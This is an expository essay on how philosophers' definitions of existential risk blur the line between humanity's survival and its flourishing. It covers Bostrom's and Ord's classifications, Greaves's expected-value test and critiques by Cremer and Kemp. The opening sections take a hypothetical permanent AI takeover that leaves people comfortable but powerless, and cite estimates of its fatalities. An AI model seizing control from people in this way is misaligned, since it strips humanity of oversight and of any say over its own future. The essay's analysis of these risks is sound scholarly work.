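# How definitions of existential risk blur the line between survival and flourishing

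## Existential risk, survival and flourishing: the background

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's whole future, as opposed to a disaster that kills many people but leaves the rest able to recover. Human extinction is the clearest example. Most philosophers who work on the subject use the term to cover more than extinction, but they disagree about how much more. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because a good deal of money and many careers now go into work that people describe as helping humanity survive.

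Would humanity have survived if AI systems permanently took control of the world but treated people well? Everyone would have food, medicine, company and free time, and towns would still elect mayors. But the AIs would hold almost all the resources and make every important decision, and no human decision would ever again affect the world's direction.

If survival only requires that some people remain alive, humanity could survive an AI takeover. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares humans after such a takeover to chimpanzees in a rainforest, who may survive for a while but only at the mercy of a stronger species. This loss of control is usually called disempowerment, and the guide treats it as existential if it is permanent, whether or not extinction follows.

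Some people who study AI think that an outcome of roughly this kind is likely. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that AIs far more capable than people would have no practical use for people, and so no reason to exploit them. Keeping people alive and well would take so little of these AIs' resources that even slight goodwill, perhaps picked up from training on human writing, might be enough. But humanity would keep only a tiny fraction of the about 4 billion galaxies that the essay estimates a civilisation starting from Earth could reach.

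Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expects that some people would probably live through a takeover. In Redwood's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he considers AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power. He guesses that this would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of the people now alive on average. The survivors would not necessarily be comfortable, and he thinks the future would probably be much less good even if they were. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader replied by putting the chance of such AIs caring even a little about people at no more than 10–15%.

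### Why the far future comes into it

The usual reason for caring about the galaxies, even if the people in the opening case are comfortable, comes from longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes this as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have also defended a more demanding version called strong longtermism. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper explains that, on this view, the most important feature of anything we do today is its effect on the far future.

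The argument starts from the claim that people who live later matter as much as people who live now. 80,000 Hours argues that if you leave broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, it makes no moral difference whether this happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. If Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, with one generation per century, a million generations are still to come, though 80,000 Hours admits that these figures are oversimplified. Suppose one nuclear war kills 99% of people and civilisation recovers, while another kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse to someone who thinks only about the present, but enormously worse to someone who also counts the later generations, because only the second war prevents them from existing.

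Critics object that nobody can predict an action's effects over such spans of time. Longtermists have responded by looking for events whose effects would, more or less by their nature, persist. Extinction is the clearest example. A permanent AI takeover would be another, which is one reason the two are so often listed together.

### Expected value and a scale from 0 to 1

Nobody knows which future will come about, so longtermists compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This requires a way to assign numbers to whole futures. A convenient one comes from a series of essays that began with MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group he set up in Oxford to study how AI will affect society.

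In Forethought's *Supplement* to the series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. They give a value of 0 to total extinction, meaning the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including any AIs that might outlast us. The death of every human being need not score 0, because AI successors might go on to do something worthwhile, or another species might evolve and build a civilisation. They give a value of 1 to the best feasible future, meaning one so good that you think there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better.

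The values between 0 and 1 compare futures with gambles, and they can mislead readers who take them as measures of how pleasant life would be. To someone who maximises expected value, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between total extinction and the best feasible future. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 is therefore worth exactly as much as moving from 0 to 0.1. MacAskill places today's world, extended far into the future, near the bottom of the scale. He also places there what he calls a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything people currently want. This placement is a moral judgement, and one could reject it while accepting the scale.

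The opening case shows how much such judgements matter. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, that the best feasible future uses all 4 billion galaxies, and that the AIs do nothing worthwhile with theirs. If humanity keeps one galaxy and uses it perfectly, the future is worth a quarter of a billionth of the best feasible one. Somebody who thinks that a few billion good lives are most of what matters, and that more galaxies add little, could rate the same future highly. So could somebody who thinks that the AIs' own lives would be worth a great deal.

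For a small example of expected value, take these invented figures:

| What happens | Probability | Value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Comfortable life under permanent AI control | 20% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Humans keep control of their future | 70% | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The expected value of the future is 0.28. (The second row takes the harsher view of the opening case.)

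A future can also have a value below 0. A world in which suffering outweighs the good is worse than an empty one, and researchers use the term "s-risk" for the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale. If life under AI control were miserable and worth −0.5, the second row would contribute −0.1 and the total would drop to 0.18. If the surviving futures were miserable enough, preventing extinction would lower the expected value. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the future is worth having on average if humanity survives this century.

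### Two aims and where they overlap

People who want to improve the long-term future commonly distinguish between making sure there is a future and making that future better if there is one. Stockpiling protective equipment against an engineered pandemic serves the first aim. For the second, MacAskill suggests in his introduction for Forethought giving advanced AI good and reflective values, working out how to govern space, and settling what rights digital beings should have. He calls the two aims Surviving and Flourishing, and later makes them the two factors of a simple model.

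In the example above, the first aim is to reduce the 10% chance of extinction, and the second is to raise the 0.4. The 20% chance of permanent AI control could fall under either aim, depending on how survival is defined. If surviving means only that people are still alive, humanity survives in 90% of cases, and the future is then worth about 0.31 on average. If it also means that people keep control, humanity survives in only 70% of cases, and the future is then worth 0.4. Both definitions give an expected value of 0.28, because they describe the same possible outcomes. But work on keeping humans in charge of AI counts as improving the future under the first definition and as raising the chance of survival under the second.

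Much of the field uses the second description. EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and adds that this can happen even if our species lives on indefinitely. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose definitions most later writers start from, both include more than extinction. 80,000 Hours explicitly includes the "lock-in of a worse future", meaning that the world gets stuck with it. MacAskill mentions permanent disempowerment alongside extinction when he explains what Surviving involves.

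If "existential catastrophe" includes bad futures in which people survive, then preventing existential catastrophe already means making the future better in some respects. How much the two aims overlap depends on how bad a future has to be to count as a catastrophe, which the term "survival" does not specify.

A narrower definition of "survival" would remove this overlap. MacAskill and Trammell consider one that rules out only futures worth exactly 0. But almost all current longtermist work would then arguably count as work on how good the future is, they write in Forethought's *Supplement*. On many moral views, a takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely to leave a future of no value. So the people who try to prevent one would be working on flourishing, though they mostly think of themselves as working on survival.

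The broad usage also causes problems in ordinary argument. *Levels of Doom*, another online essay, argues that someone whose real fear is that AI will kill everyone may put the case in terms of existential risk. That claim is easier to defend, because disempowerment is enough to make it true, but a listener who takes it to be about extinction accepts something the argument did not establish. The essay favours keeping a separate term for the danger that AI kills everyone, partly because some people would not regard disempowerment as bad, or would think it unavoidable even in a good future.

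### What depends on the wording

People use the two aims to decide what to work on. 80,000 Hours estimates that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact by more than 100, and advises readers to look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. MacAskill and Trammell compare Surviving with Flourishing on much the same three grounds. They conclude that the ideal mix includes plenty of both, so personal fit will often decide which one someone should work on. Such comparisons require first deciding which work belongs under each heading.

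It is not always obvious whether work on a risk counts as protecting survival or improving flourishing. One example is the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power and rule permanently. 80,000 Hours puts AI-enabled concentration of power among its top three problems, nearly level with loss of control of AI and engineered pandemics, and a permanent dictatorship would fit its definition of an existential threat. Forethought's introduction lists reducing the risk of human concentration of power as a promising way to improve Flourishing. The same work could therefore be described as preventing existential catastrophe or as making good futures better.

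Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a rough count of about $400 million for its AI safety grants that year and an estimate of $1 billion for 2026. The smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund supports "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026 it planned a separate track of $2–4 million for projects that use AI to strengthen freedom and avoid concentrations of authority. The fund can support such projects without deciding whether they serve survival or flourishing, but a donor who has resolved to give to only one of those aims has to decide.

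Whether work is classed under survival or flourishing also affects how neglected each aim appears. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them in check. Only tens focus directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. If survival includes avoiding disempowerment, all the alignment and control researchers count towards survival. If survival means only that people stay alive, their efforts to prevent a takeover in which everyone lives comfortably count towards flourishing instead, which makes flourishing look less neglected.

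## How Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe

The term "existential risk" has covered more than extinction since Bostrom (2002) introduced it in *Existential Risks*. The paper grades risks by how many people they affect and how badly. For one person, the most severe grade, "terminal", includes death, permanent severe brain injury, and a lifetime in prison. An existential risk is a terminal risk to all of humankind and its successors, so its victims might be dead, or alive in something like the prisoner's position.

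Bostrom's definition covers risks that could wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first part is fairly easy to apply because it depends only on whether any such life survives, but applying the second requires a view about what humanity could have become.

Bostrom (2013) reworded his 2002 definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where an existential risk threatens either the premature end of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He kept "permanent" and "drastic" from 2002 and added "premature" and "desirable".

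Humanity will inevitably die out, because the universe will run out of usable energy. Bostrom's 2002 definition, taken literally, counted this as an existential disaster, so he had to exempt it in his discussion. His later definition includes the exemption through the word "premature", which he takes to mean before "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. If humanity reaches that point, realises a good part of its potential and only then dies out because of the laws of physics, Bostrom calls the result an existential success.

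"Permanent" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible, but Bostrom classes both as endurable. "Drastic" excludes permanent losses that are too small. If an irreversible mistake deprived humanity of a tenth of everything it could have achieved, the loss might be greater than all the harm in history so far, but it would still not be existential.

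The word "desirable" makes the most difference. It was not in the 2002 definition, but Bostrom used it in one of the categories he set out below that definition, and he admitted that nobody can tell which scenarios belong in that category without knowing what is desirable. He suggested, for example, that because many people want very much not to die, a desirable future might have to include as many as possible of those now alive. A smooth transition to a far better world would then still be a major existential disaster if it took eighty years, because almost everyone alive today would miss it (unless medicine could extend their lives, or freeze and revive them). Even today's ordinary deaths, which he put at 150,000 a day, might be part of an existential disaster already under way. Bostrom did not try to settle whether this view of desirability is right.

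Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, has the shortest definition. An existential risk threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe is that destruction. The definition no longer lists extinction separately, treating it as just the most obvious way to destroy potential. Ord restores most of Bostrom's qualifications when he explains what he means. A collapse has to be truly unrecoverable, and humanity does not suffer an existential catastrophe if it dies out after fulfilling its potential. Convergence Analysis, a research group, also quotes him as saying that very little potential may remain afterwards, though he leaves the threshold vague. The group would prefer the definition to refer to "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, since readers could take "destruction" to mean that nothing is left.

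Ord's definition drops Bostrom's separate clause on extinction, which makes survival and flourishing harder to keep apart. The first half of Bostrom's definition could stand alone as a definition of failing to survive. Ord's definition can't be split this way, because under it extinction is a catastrophe on account of the future it prevents.

Short of extinction, none of the three definitions depends on how many people die. The nuclear war in the earlier example, which kills 99% of people, falls outside all of them because civilisation recovers. Ord says he has to set aside even new dark ages, though they would be terrible.

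### Bostrom's four classes

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In 2013 he replaced these with four classes, which he defines by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. Two of the classes have subclasses. The last column of the table applies only to the example given, and other cases in the same class could go differently.

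| Class | Example | Does anyone die early? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction, before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes |
| Permanent stagnation: unrecovered collapse | Nuclear war destroys civilisation, and the survivors' descendants never rebuild it | Yes |
| Permanent stagnation: plateauing | A stable world government blocks further technological change | No |
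| Permanent stagnation: recurrent collapse | Civilisation rebuilds and collapses again and again, until humanity dies out | Yes |
| Flawed realisation: unconsummated | Mature technology supports vast numbers of minds that are far less happy than they could have been | No |
| Flawed realisation: ephemeral | After an excellent start, rival groups race to colonise space and waste most of its resources | No |
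| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and hostile aliens later destroy it | Yes |

Even extinction could happen without early deaths, for example if everyone decided to stop having children. Bostrom mentioned this possibility in 2002 but thought it unlikely.

Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness. He argues that people alive now can affect what happens after technological maturity only by making sure that humanity gets there in good condition.

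Bostrom says that the first two classes rest on purely descriptive criteria and the other two on normative ones. An observer with enough information could establish that humanity had stagnated without judging whether this was bad, but identifying flawed realisation requires a value judgement. In this class, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that the future contains only a small part of the value it could have contained and that nobody can feasibly put this right later.

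Calling a future a flawed realisation is therefore a judgement about its quality. A world whose people were rich, safe and numerous for billions of years could still be an existential catastrophe if it fell far enough short of what was possible. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that if helping wild animals is an important value, a technologically mature civilisation that left them to suffer could count as flawed. He also imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, he writes, they would face one more serious existential risk, that of choosing badly.

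### Ord's tree

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but, in Ord's words, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord illustrates collapse with a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild and have to live as foragers. A great many people would presumably die in such a collapse, but not necessarily in any of the dystopias. Ord divides these by how many of their inhabitants want them.

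An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but no one can safely be the first to stop. As long as they all obey, nobody dies early. In a more realistic version, each person does best by using up resources, whatever the others do, and everyone ends up poorer.

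In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. Ord's example in the interview is "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes over the whole planet and enslaves its people. This could involve a lot of killing, but the online essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that such a regime might come to power with little or no bloodshed.

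In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have. Convergence Analysis quotes three of Ord's examples, in which people never recognise some important injustice and so continue it for ever, permanently adopt a single fundamentalist religion, or deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Nobody has to die early in any of these worlds, and the people living in them may never think anything has gone wrong.

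Ord argues that permanently keeping the world as it is now, for example through an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe if our potential is much greater than what we have achieved so far. The word "catastrophe" may seem odd here, and Ord defends it by comparing the situation to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but may have lost most of what life could have offered.

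The comparison works well for a reader who already knows what the child is missing, but people disagree about what a whole civilisation would be missing. The EA Forum entry describes a world in which everyone for ever lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted with this outcome. But a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia, because a world built to produce good experiences could contain enormously more happiness. Somebody who cares mainly about preventing suffering, on the other hand, may not regard even the world of unfeeling machines as a catastrophe, since nobody in it suffers.

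Calling a society a desired dystopia therefore means overruling the people who live in it. They are alive and content with their society, and the only complaint against it is that it is much worse than it could have been. Teaching people to notice an injustice that everyone currently accepts would ordinarily count as moral progress. Under Ord's definition, it can also reduce existential risk if nobody would ever notice the injustice otherwise.

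### Who counts as "humanity"

Both Bostrom and Ord use "humanity" to include more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and a culture that builds on itself. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species coincide with what is valuable. He thinks it might be very good if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

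Ord reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Convergence Analysis quotes his explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He includes in "humanity" any other moral agents we might create, and he counts our effects on animals and anyone else as part of the value of our potential.

So every human being could disappear without an existential catastrophe, provided that worthy successors took over. Read literally, Bostrom's definition of human extinction is the end of all intelligent life from Earth, including AI. He has not always kept to this definition. In 2002, he listed among the ways for such life to go extinct a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills everyone in the process. But that machine also comes from Earth and is presumably intelligent.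 If it carries on calculating, intelligent life from Earth has not died out, and even though everybody is dead, the disaster is existential only if we judge the machine's future to be worth very little.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, avoids part of this problem. She suggests that the best definition based on extinction alone would refer to the premature end of intelligent, sentient life from Earth (sentient meaning able to have experiences). An AI that feels nothing would then no longer count as a survivor. But she adds that a takeover by such an AI need not be a catastrophe, even if humans die out, because the AI might create many other beings with good lives.

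The literal wording of Bostrom's definition would seem to include another species that evolved intelligence on Earth after we had gone. But Convergence Analysis quotes a later remark of his that such a species' fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The group prefers to refer to humanity and its descendants. It accepts the strange consequence that an existential catastrophe might not be very bad if an unrelated species, or aliens, would do something just as worthwhile in our place.

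"Humanity" may also mean more than the humans in it. Ord writes that cooperation allowed early people to form "something greater than ourselves", and that humanity is remarkable in a way that a single human in the wilderness is not. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophy paper about the meaning of the word, takes this to imply that if humans stopped cooperating they would go on existing, but not as humanity. On that reading, whether humanity exists depends partly on how people live. But Ord is telling the story of our species in that passage, not stating a definition, so it would be unfair to rest much on it.

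### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that these definitions include a particular vision of the future, which they call the techno-utopian approach and trace to three commitments. The first is transhumanism. Transhumanists see value in ways of living beyond the human, for example as digital minds or with heavily modified bodies. The second is total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, and so want as many happy people as possible to exist, whoever they are. The third is strong longtermism.

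Their most persuasive evidence is Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation. If people lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years without much new technology, Bostrom's scheme would count this as an existential catastrophe, just as it would count extinction in a nuclear war in the near future. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this unintuitive.

Cremer and Kemp also try to show that few people share the underlying views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and only some of those can be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male. The second figure is weak evidence because it describes who joined the association, not how many other people would agree with its members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that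 nobody knows how many would. They also accept that an unusual view may be correct. They object that letting a small group's values decide what counts as a danger to everybody is undemocratic, and risky when we are so unsure about morality.

The best reply is that "potential" is a placeholder for whatever turns out to be valuable. Ord understands our potential as the set of all futures still open to us, and deliberately does not specify how those futures determine its size. He wants humanity first to reduce the risks to a low level, and then to take its time deciding what to do with its future, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Bostrom similarly argues that if we are deeply unsure about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. He also gives reasons that don't depend on adding up well-being. One is the philosopher Robert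 Adams's view that the human future is a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Another is that we might have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us.

This answers the charge of total utilitarianism well. Bostrom's definition does not depend on his 2013 assumption that the value of lives adds up, which he uses to calculate how much value would be lost in an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares about justice, knowledge or the survival of particular traditions can put those in the placeholder.

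The reply is less successful against the charge of transhumanism. It works for Bostrom's one-sentence definition, since people who think the sustainable billion years would be wonderful can say that humanity's potential for desirable development is intact, but not for his list of classes, because he defines permanent stagnation by technology alone. Bostrom can answer that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and that some might be relatively harmless or might prevent something worse. But then showing that an outcome is an existential catastrophe is not enough to show that it is worth preventing, and the concept was meant to help people decide what to prevent. Ord is more careful, because he counts giving up technological progress as a catastrophe only if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now.

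As for longtermism, all three definitions do define catastrophes by what happens to the future, whatever one puts in the placeholder. They do not imply that the future matters more than the present, so a person could accept them and work only on malaria. Still, people who worry mainly about the present would group disasters differently. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. On a view like hers, a nuclear war that killed 99% of us would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, and a desired dystopia in the distant future might hardly matter.

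Cremer and Kemp anticipate the placeholder reply, and one of their several objections is that it gets things in the wrong order. Ord wants us to make our potential safe before we work out what it is, but they ask how we would know that it was safe. They concede that this question has a reasonable answer in some cases. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many futures that people might want. This concession covers extinction and probably most kinds of collapse.

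It does not cover desired dystopia. Believers might regard a world that permanently adopted their religion as the fulfilment of humanity's potential. Ord could answer that he objects to the permanence, not the religion, because people could never correct a mistake. This answer is strong and requires no opinion about which religion is true, but it applies equally to making something good permanent. A ban on slavery that no one could ever repeal would also close off possible futures, and few people would call it even a small step towards catastrophe. Explaining the difference requires saying which options are worth keeping, and Cremer and Kemp are right that this is already a moral judgement.

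Precautions against catastrophe can close off options too. Bostrom has argued that preventing some future technologies from destroying civilisation might require surveillance of everyone. Cremer and Kemp say some people would find this appealing and others would be appalled. Bostrom himself warns that global controls strong enough to prevent such destruction could create very significant existential risks, because a repressive regime might use them to cause permanent stagnation or a flawed realisation. Anyone choosing between the two dangers has to decide, without waiting for the Long Reflection, how bad such a regime would be compared with the catastrophe the controls are meant to prevent.

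So the reply shows that one can use these definitions without being a utilitarian or a transhumanist, but it doesn't show that one can use them without taking a position on what makes a future good. Bostrom acknowledges that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion" and compares it to democracy. People don't need political opinions to see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but they do need them to judge whether some real countries are. Cremer and Kemp even prefer his open commitments to more abstract definitions, which they think can hide an author's values, sometimes from the author too.

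Cremer and Kemp would rather have researchers study the chances of extinction and of global catastrophe as scientific questions, and treat the ethics of extinction, and of different kinds of society, as separate inquiries. This would give "survival" a meaning that people with different values could share. As they recognise, it would not remove the arguments about value, because someone would still have to decide which precautions are worth taking. Dystopia, which makes up one branch of Ord's tree, would mostly fall under the ethical inquiries.

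### The word "existential"

A simpler complaint is that the word "existential" misleads people. They will naturally assume that an existential threat endangers somebody's existence, but a plateau or a desired dystopia does not. In *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, a University of Oxford article for alumni, Ord argues that the term "existential risk" is literal, but the outcomes he lists include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, which people could survive. The term has also confused journalists. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction.

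Some researchers also use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction. Convergence Analysis links to several discussions that do this, and advises people who mean extinction to say so. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, distinguishes the two terms. It uses Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk and notes that this includes irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios".

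Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint, but replies that it is a reason to find a better word, not to give up the concept. People who study these risks are at least as worried about some outcomes short of extinction, such as permanent totalitarian rule, as they are about extinction, and they need a term that covers them all. She keeps "existential" to be consistent with what others have written. That is reasonable in a philosophy paper, whose readers will see the definition, but it does not help someone who reads the word in a headline.

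Her second reply is that the broader notion does concern the existence of something, perhaps "a flourishing future of humanity". This seems too easy, since almost any loss can be described this way. For example, a company that misses its sales target has lost the existence of a profitable year. The reply also removes the ordinary contrast between existing and doing well, because what must survive is now a future in which people flourish.

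## What it means to lose potential

Ord's definition leaves open how to measure humanity's potential, so it's unclear whether a civilisation has lost any if it keeps all its options but becomes much less likely to choose the good ones. Greaves takes up this kind of question in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a 2023 working paper that *The Monist* published the next year. She compares definitions based on extinction, the actual loss of future value, the expected loss of future value, and the loss of potential. She prefers the one based on expected value, which puts a future that never happens on the same scale as one that goes badly.

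### Why extinction is not enough

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves rejects this because humanity has to die out eventually, and successors of another kind might carry on whatever matters about us. The same reasons led Bostrom to qualify his own definition. Referring to life "on Earth" would not work either. If people had moved to other planets and were thriving there, Earth becoming uninhabitable would not be an existential catastrophe. And if everyone from Earth died, a happy alien civilisation elsewhere would not reduce the loss.

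Even with these corrections, a definition based on extinction leaves out unrecoverable collapse and permanent totalitarian rule. Greaves also mentions extreme climate change, which might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. In all these cases people survive, but there are far fewer of them than there could have been, or their lives are far worse.

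Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a case where humanity dies out but an extinction-only definition picks the wrong event as the catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades and nobody survives. Under an extinction-only definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that the eruption was bad, but they think most of the damage happened when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

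If the regime had learned to survive eruptions and had lasted as long as the laws of physics allow, there would have been no early extinction. Under an extinction-only definition, nothing in that history would then be a catastrophe, not even the takeover. Anyone who thinks the takeover was a catastrophe only because it led to extinction would have to accept this.

### Actual and expected losses

Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She takes that value to be what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Whether an event counts depends on what actually happens afterwards, so people could never be certain at the time that an existential catastrophe had occurred. A world dictatorship that everyone expected to last forever would not count if it collapsed ten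 years later. It would still make sense to talk about existential risk beforehand, because people could estimate the chance that a takeover would be permanent.

This definition also has an odd consequence. Suppose you help somebody across the road. This slightly changes the timing of their day, and after enough such changes, different people meet and different children are born. If a descendant of one of those children sets up a permanent dictatorship a century later, then under this definition your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this strange but not obviously harmful. Nobody could have predicted the dictatorship, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to one, so the definition gives nobody a reason to refuse.

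Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would make the Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe, because of the deaths it involved, and would exclude helping somebody across a road, which involves none. But Greaves points out that this rule would also exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, because most of what humanity loses through extinction or a permanent dictatorship is lost over all the time that follows. If extinction were painless, the event itself might involve hardly any harm.

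She therefore turns to expected value. Helping a pedestrian leaves the future's expected value roughly unchanged, because nobody has any reason to think it makes a dictatorship more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed in 2015 defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

### The test and its threshold

Greaves states the test as an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

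E(V) − E(V if C) > α × (E(V) − E(V if X))

V is the value of the way the world turns out, and E(V) is its expected value, based on the probabilities that a particular person's evidence supports at a particular time. The answer can therefore vary between people and over time. E(V if C) is the expected value if C happens, and E(V if X) is the expected value if X, the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, happens instead. α (alpha) is the fraction that counts as "large".

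The left-hand side is the expected value that C would destroy, and the part in brackets on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. So C is an existential catastrophe if it would destroy more than α times as much expected value as extinction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts that any choice is somewhat arbitrary and thinks this is appropriate, because the concept is vague in the same way.

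In the example that introduced expected value, the future was worth 0.28 on a scale where extinction is worth 0. To count as an existential catastrophe, an event has to bring this value below 0.14 if α is 50%, or below 0.028 if α is 90%. Suppose that a stable world government permanently blocks technological change, and that the resulting future is worth 0.1. This destroys 64% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

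Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe for any α below 100%, as long as the future is worth having. The choice of α only matters for futures in which somebody survives. With a high threshold, such a future counts only if it is nearly as bad as no future at all. With a lower threshold, such as 50%, it only has to be less than half as good as we had expected, so more work to improve the future also counts as preventing existential catastrophe. Ord's remark that very little potential may remain suggests a threshold closer to 90%.

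Any threshold also treats very similar losses differently. If α is 50%, an event that destroys 51% of expected value is an existential catastrophe and an event that destroys 49% is not, even though preventing the second would be almost as valuable and might be much easier. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) question why longtermists should concentrate on drastic losses at all, and propose that they consider any event where our decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

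Greaves adds a condition that the inequality lacks, which is that the loss must be permanent. She imagines a powerful sadist who, this century, creates more people than we expect to live in all of history after 2200 and tortures all of them throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, so the case satisfies the inequality. Greaves would rather exclude it, because it is unrealistic and because the outcomes that people actually worry about would make the whole of the future worse. Her preferred definition therefore requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

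### Catastrophes and bad news

Expected value depends on what people know, which makes it easy to confuse a catastrophe with the discovery of one. In the case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Life becomes grim for most people, but some form a resistance movement and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. If everyone else found out, their estimate of the future's value would collapse. Yet it seems wrong to call the discovery an existential catastrophe, because humanity had already lost its potential when the regime took over.

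Whether the discovery passes the test depends on what it means to suppose that an event happens. One method, conditioning, is based on what people should believe once they learn of the event. Suppose people gave the regime a 10% chance of being permanent, and thought the future would be worth 0.5 if the regime fell and 0 if it didn't. Learning that it is permanent should reduce their expected value from 0.45 to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. The other method, counterfactual imaging, is based on what the event would cause. Finding out that the regime is permanent wouldn't make it permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10%, the expected value at 0.45, and the discovery doesn't count. Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she doubts that conditioning would lead anyone to spend money badly.

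Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a definition based on people's own expectations could count learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought as an existential catastrophe, even though such news reveals no catastrophe. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader noticed that under such a definition, people could keep expected value high by refusing to look into existential risks. One of the report's authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this. He thought of these as roughly the average of what many hypothetical observers would believe. Another reader did not see how averaging subjective opinions would produce anything objective.

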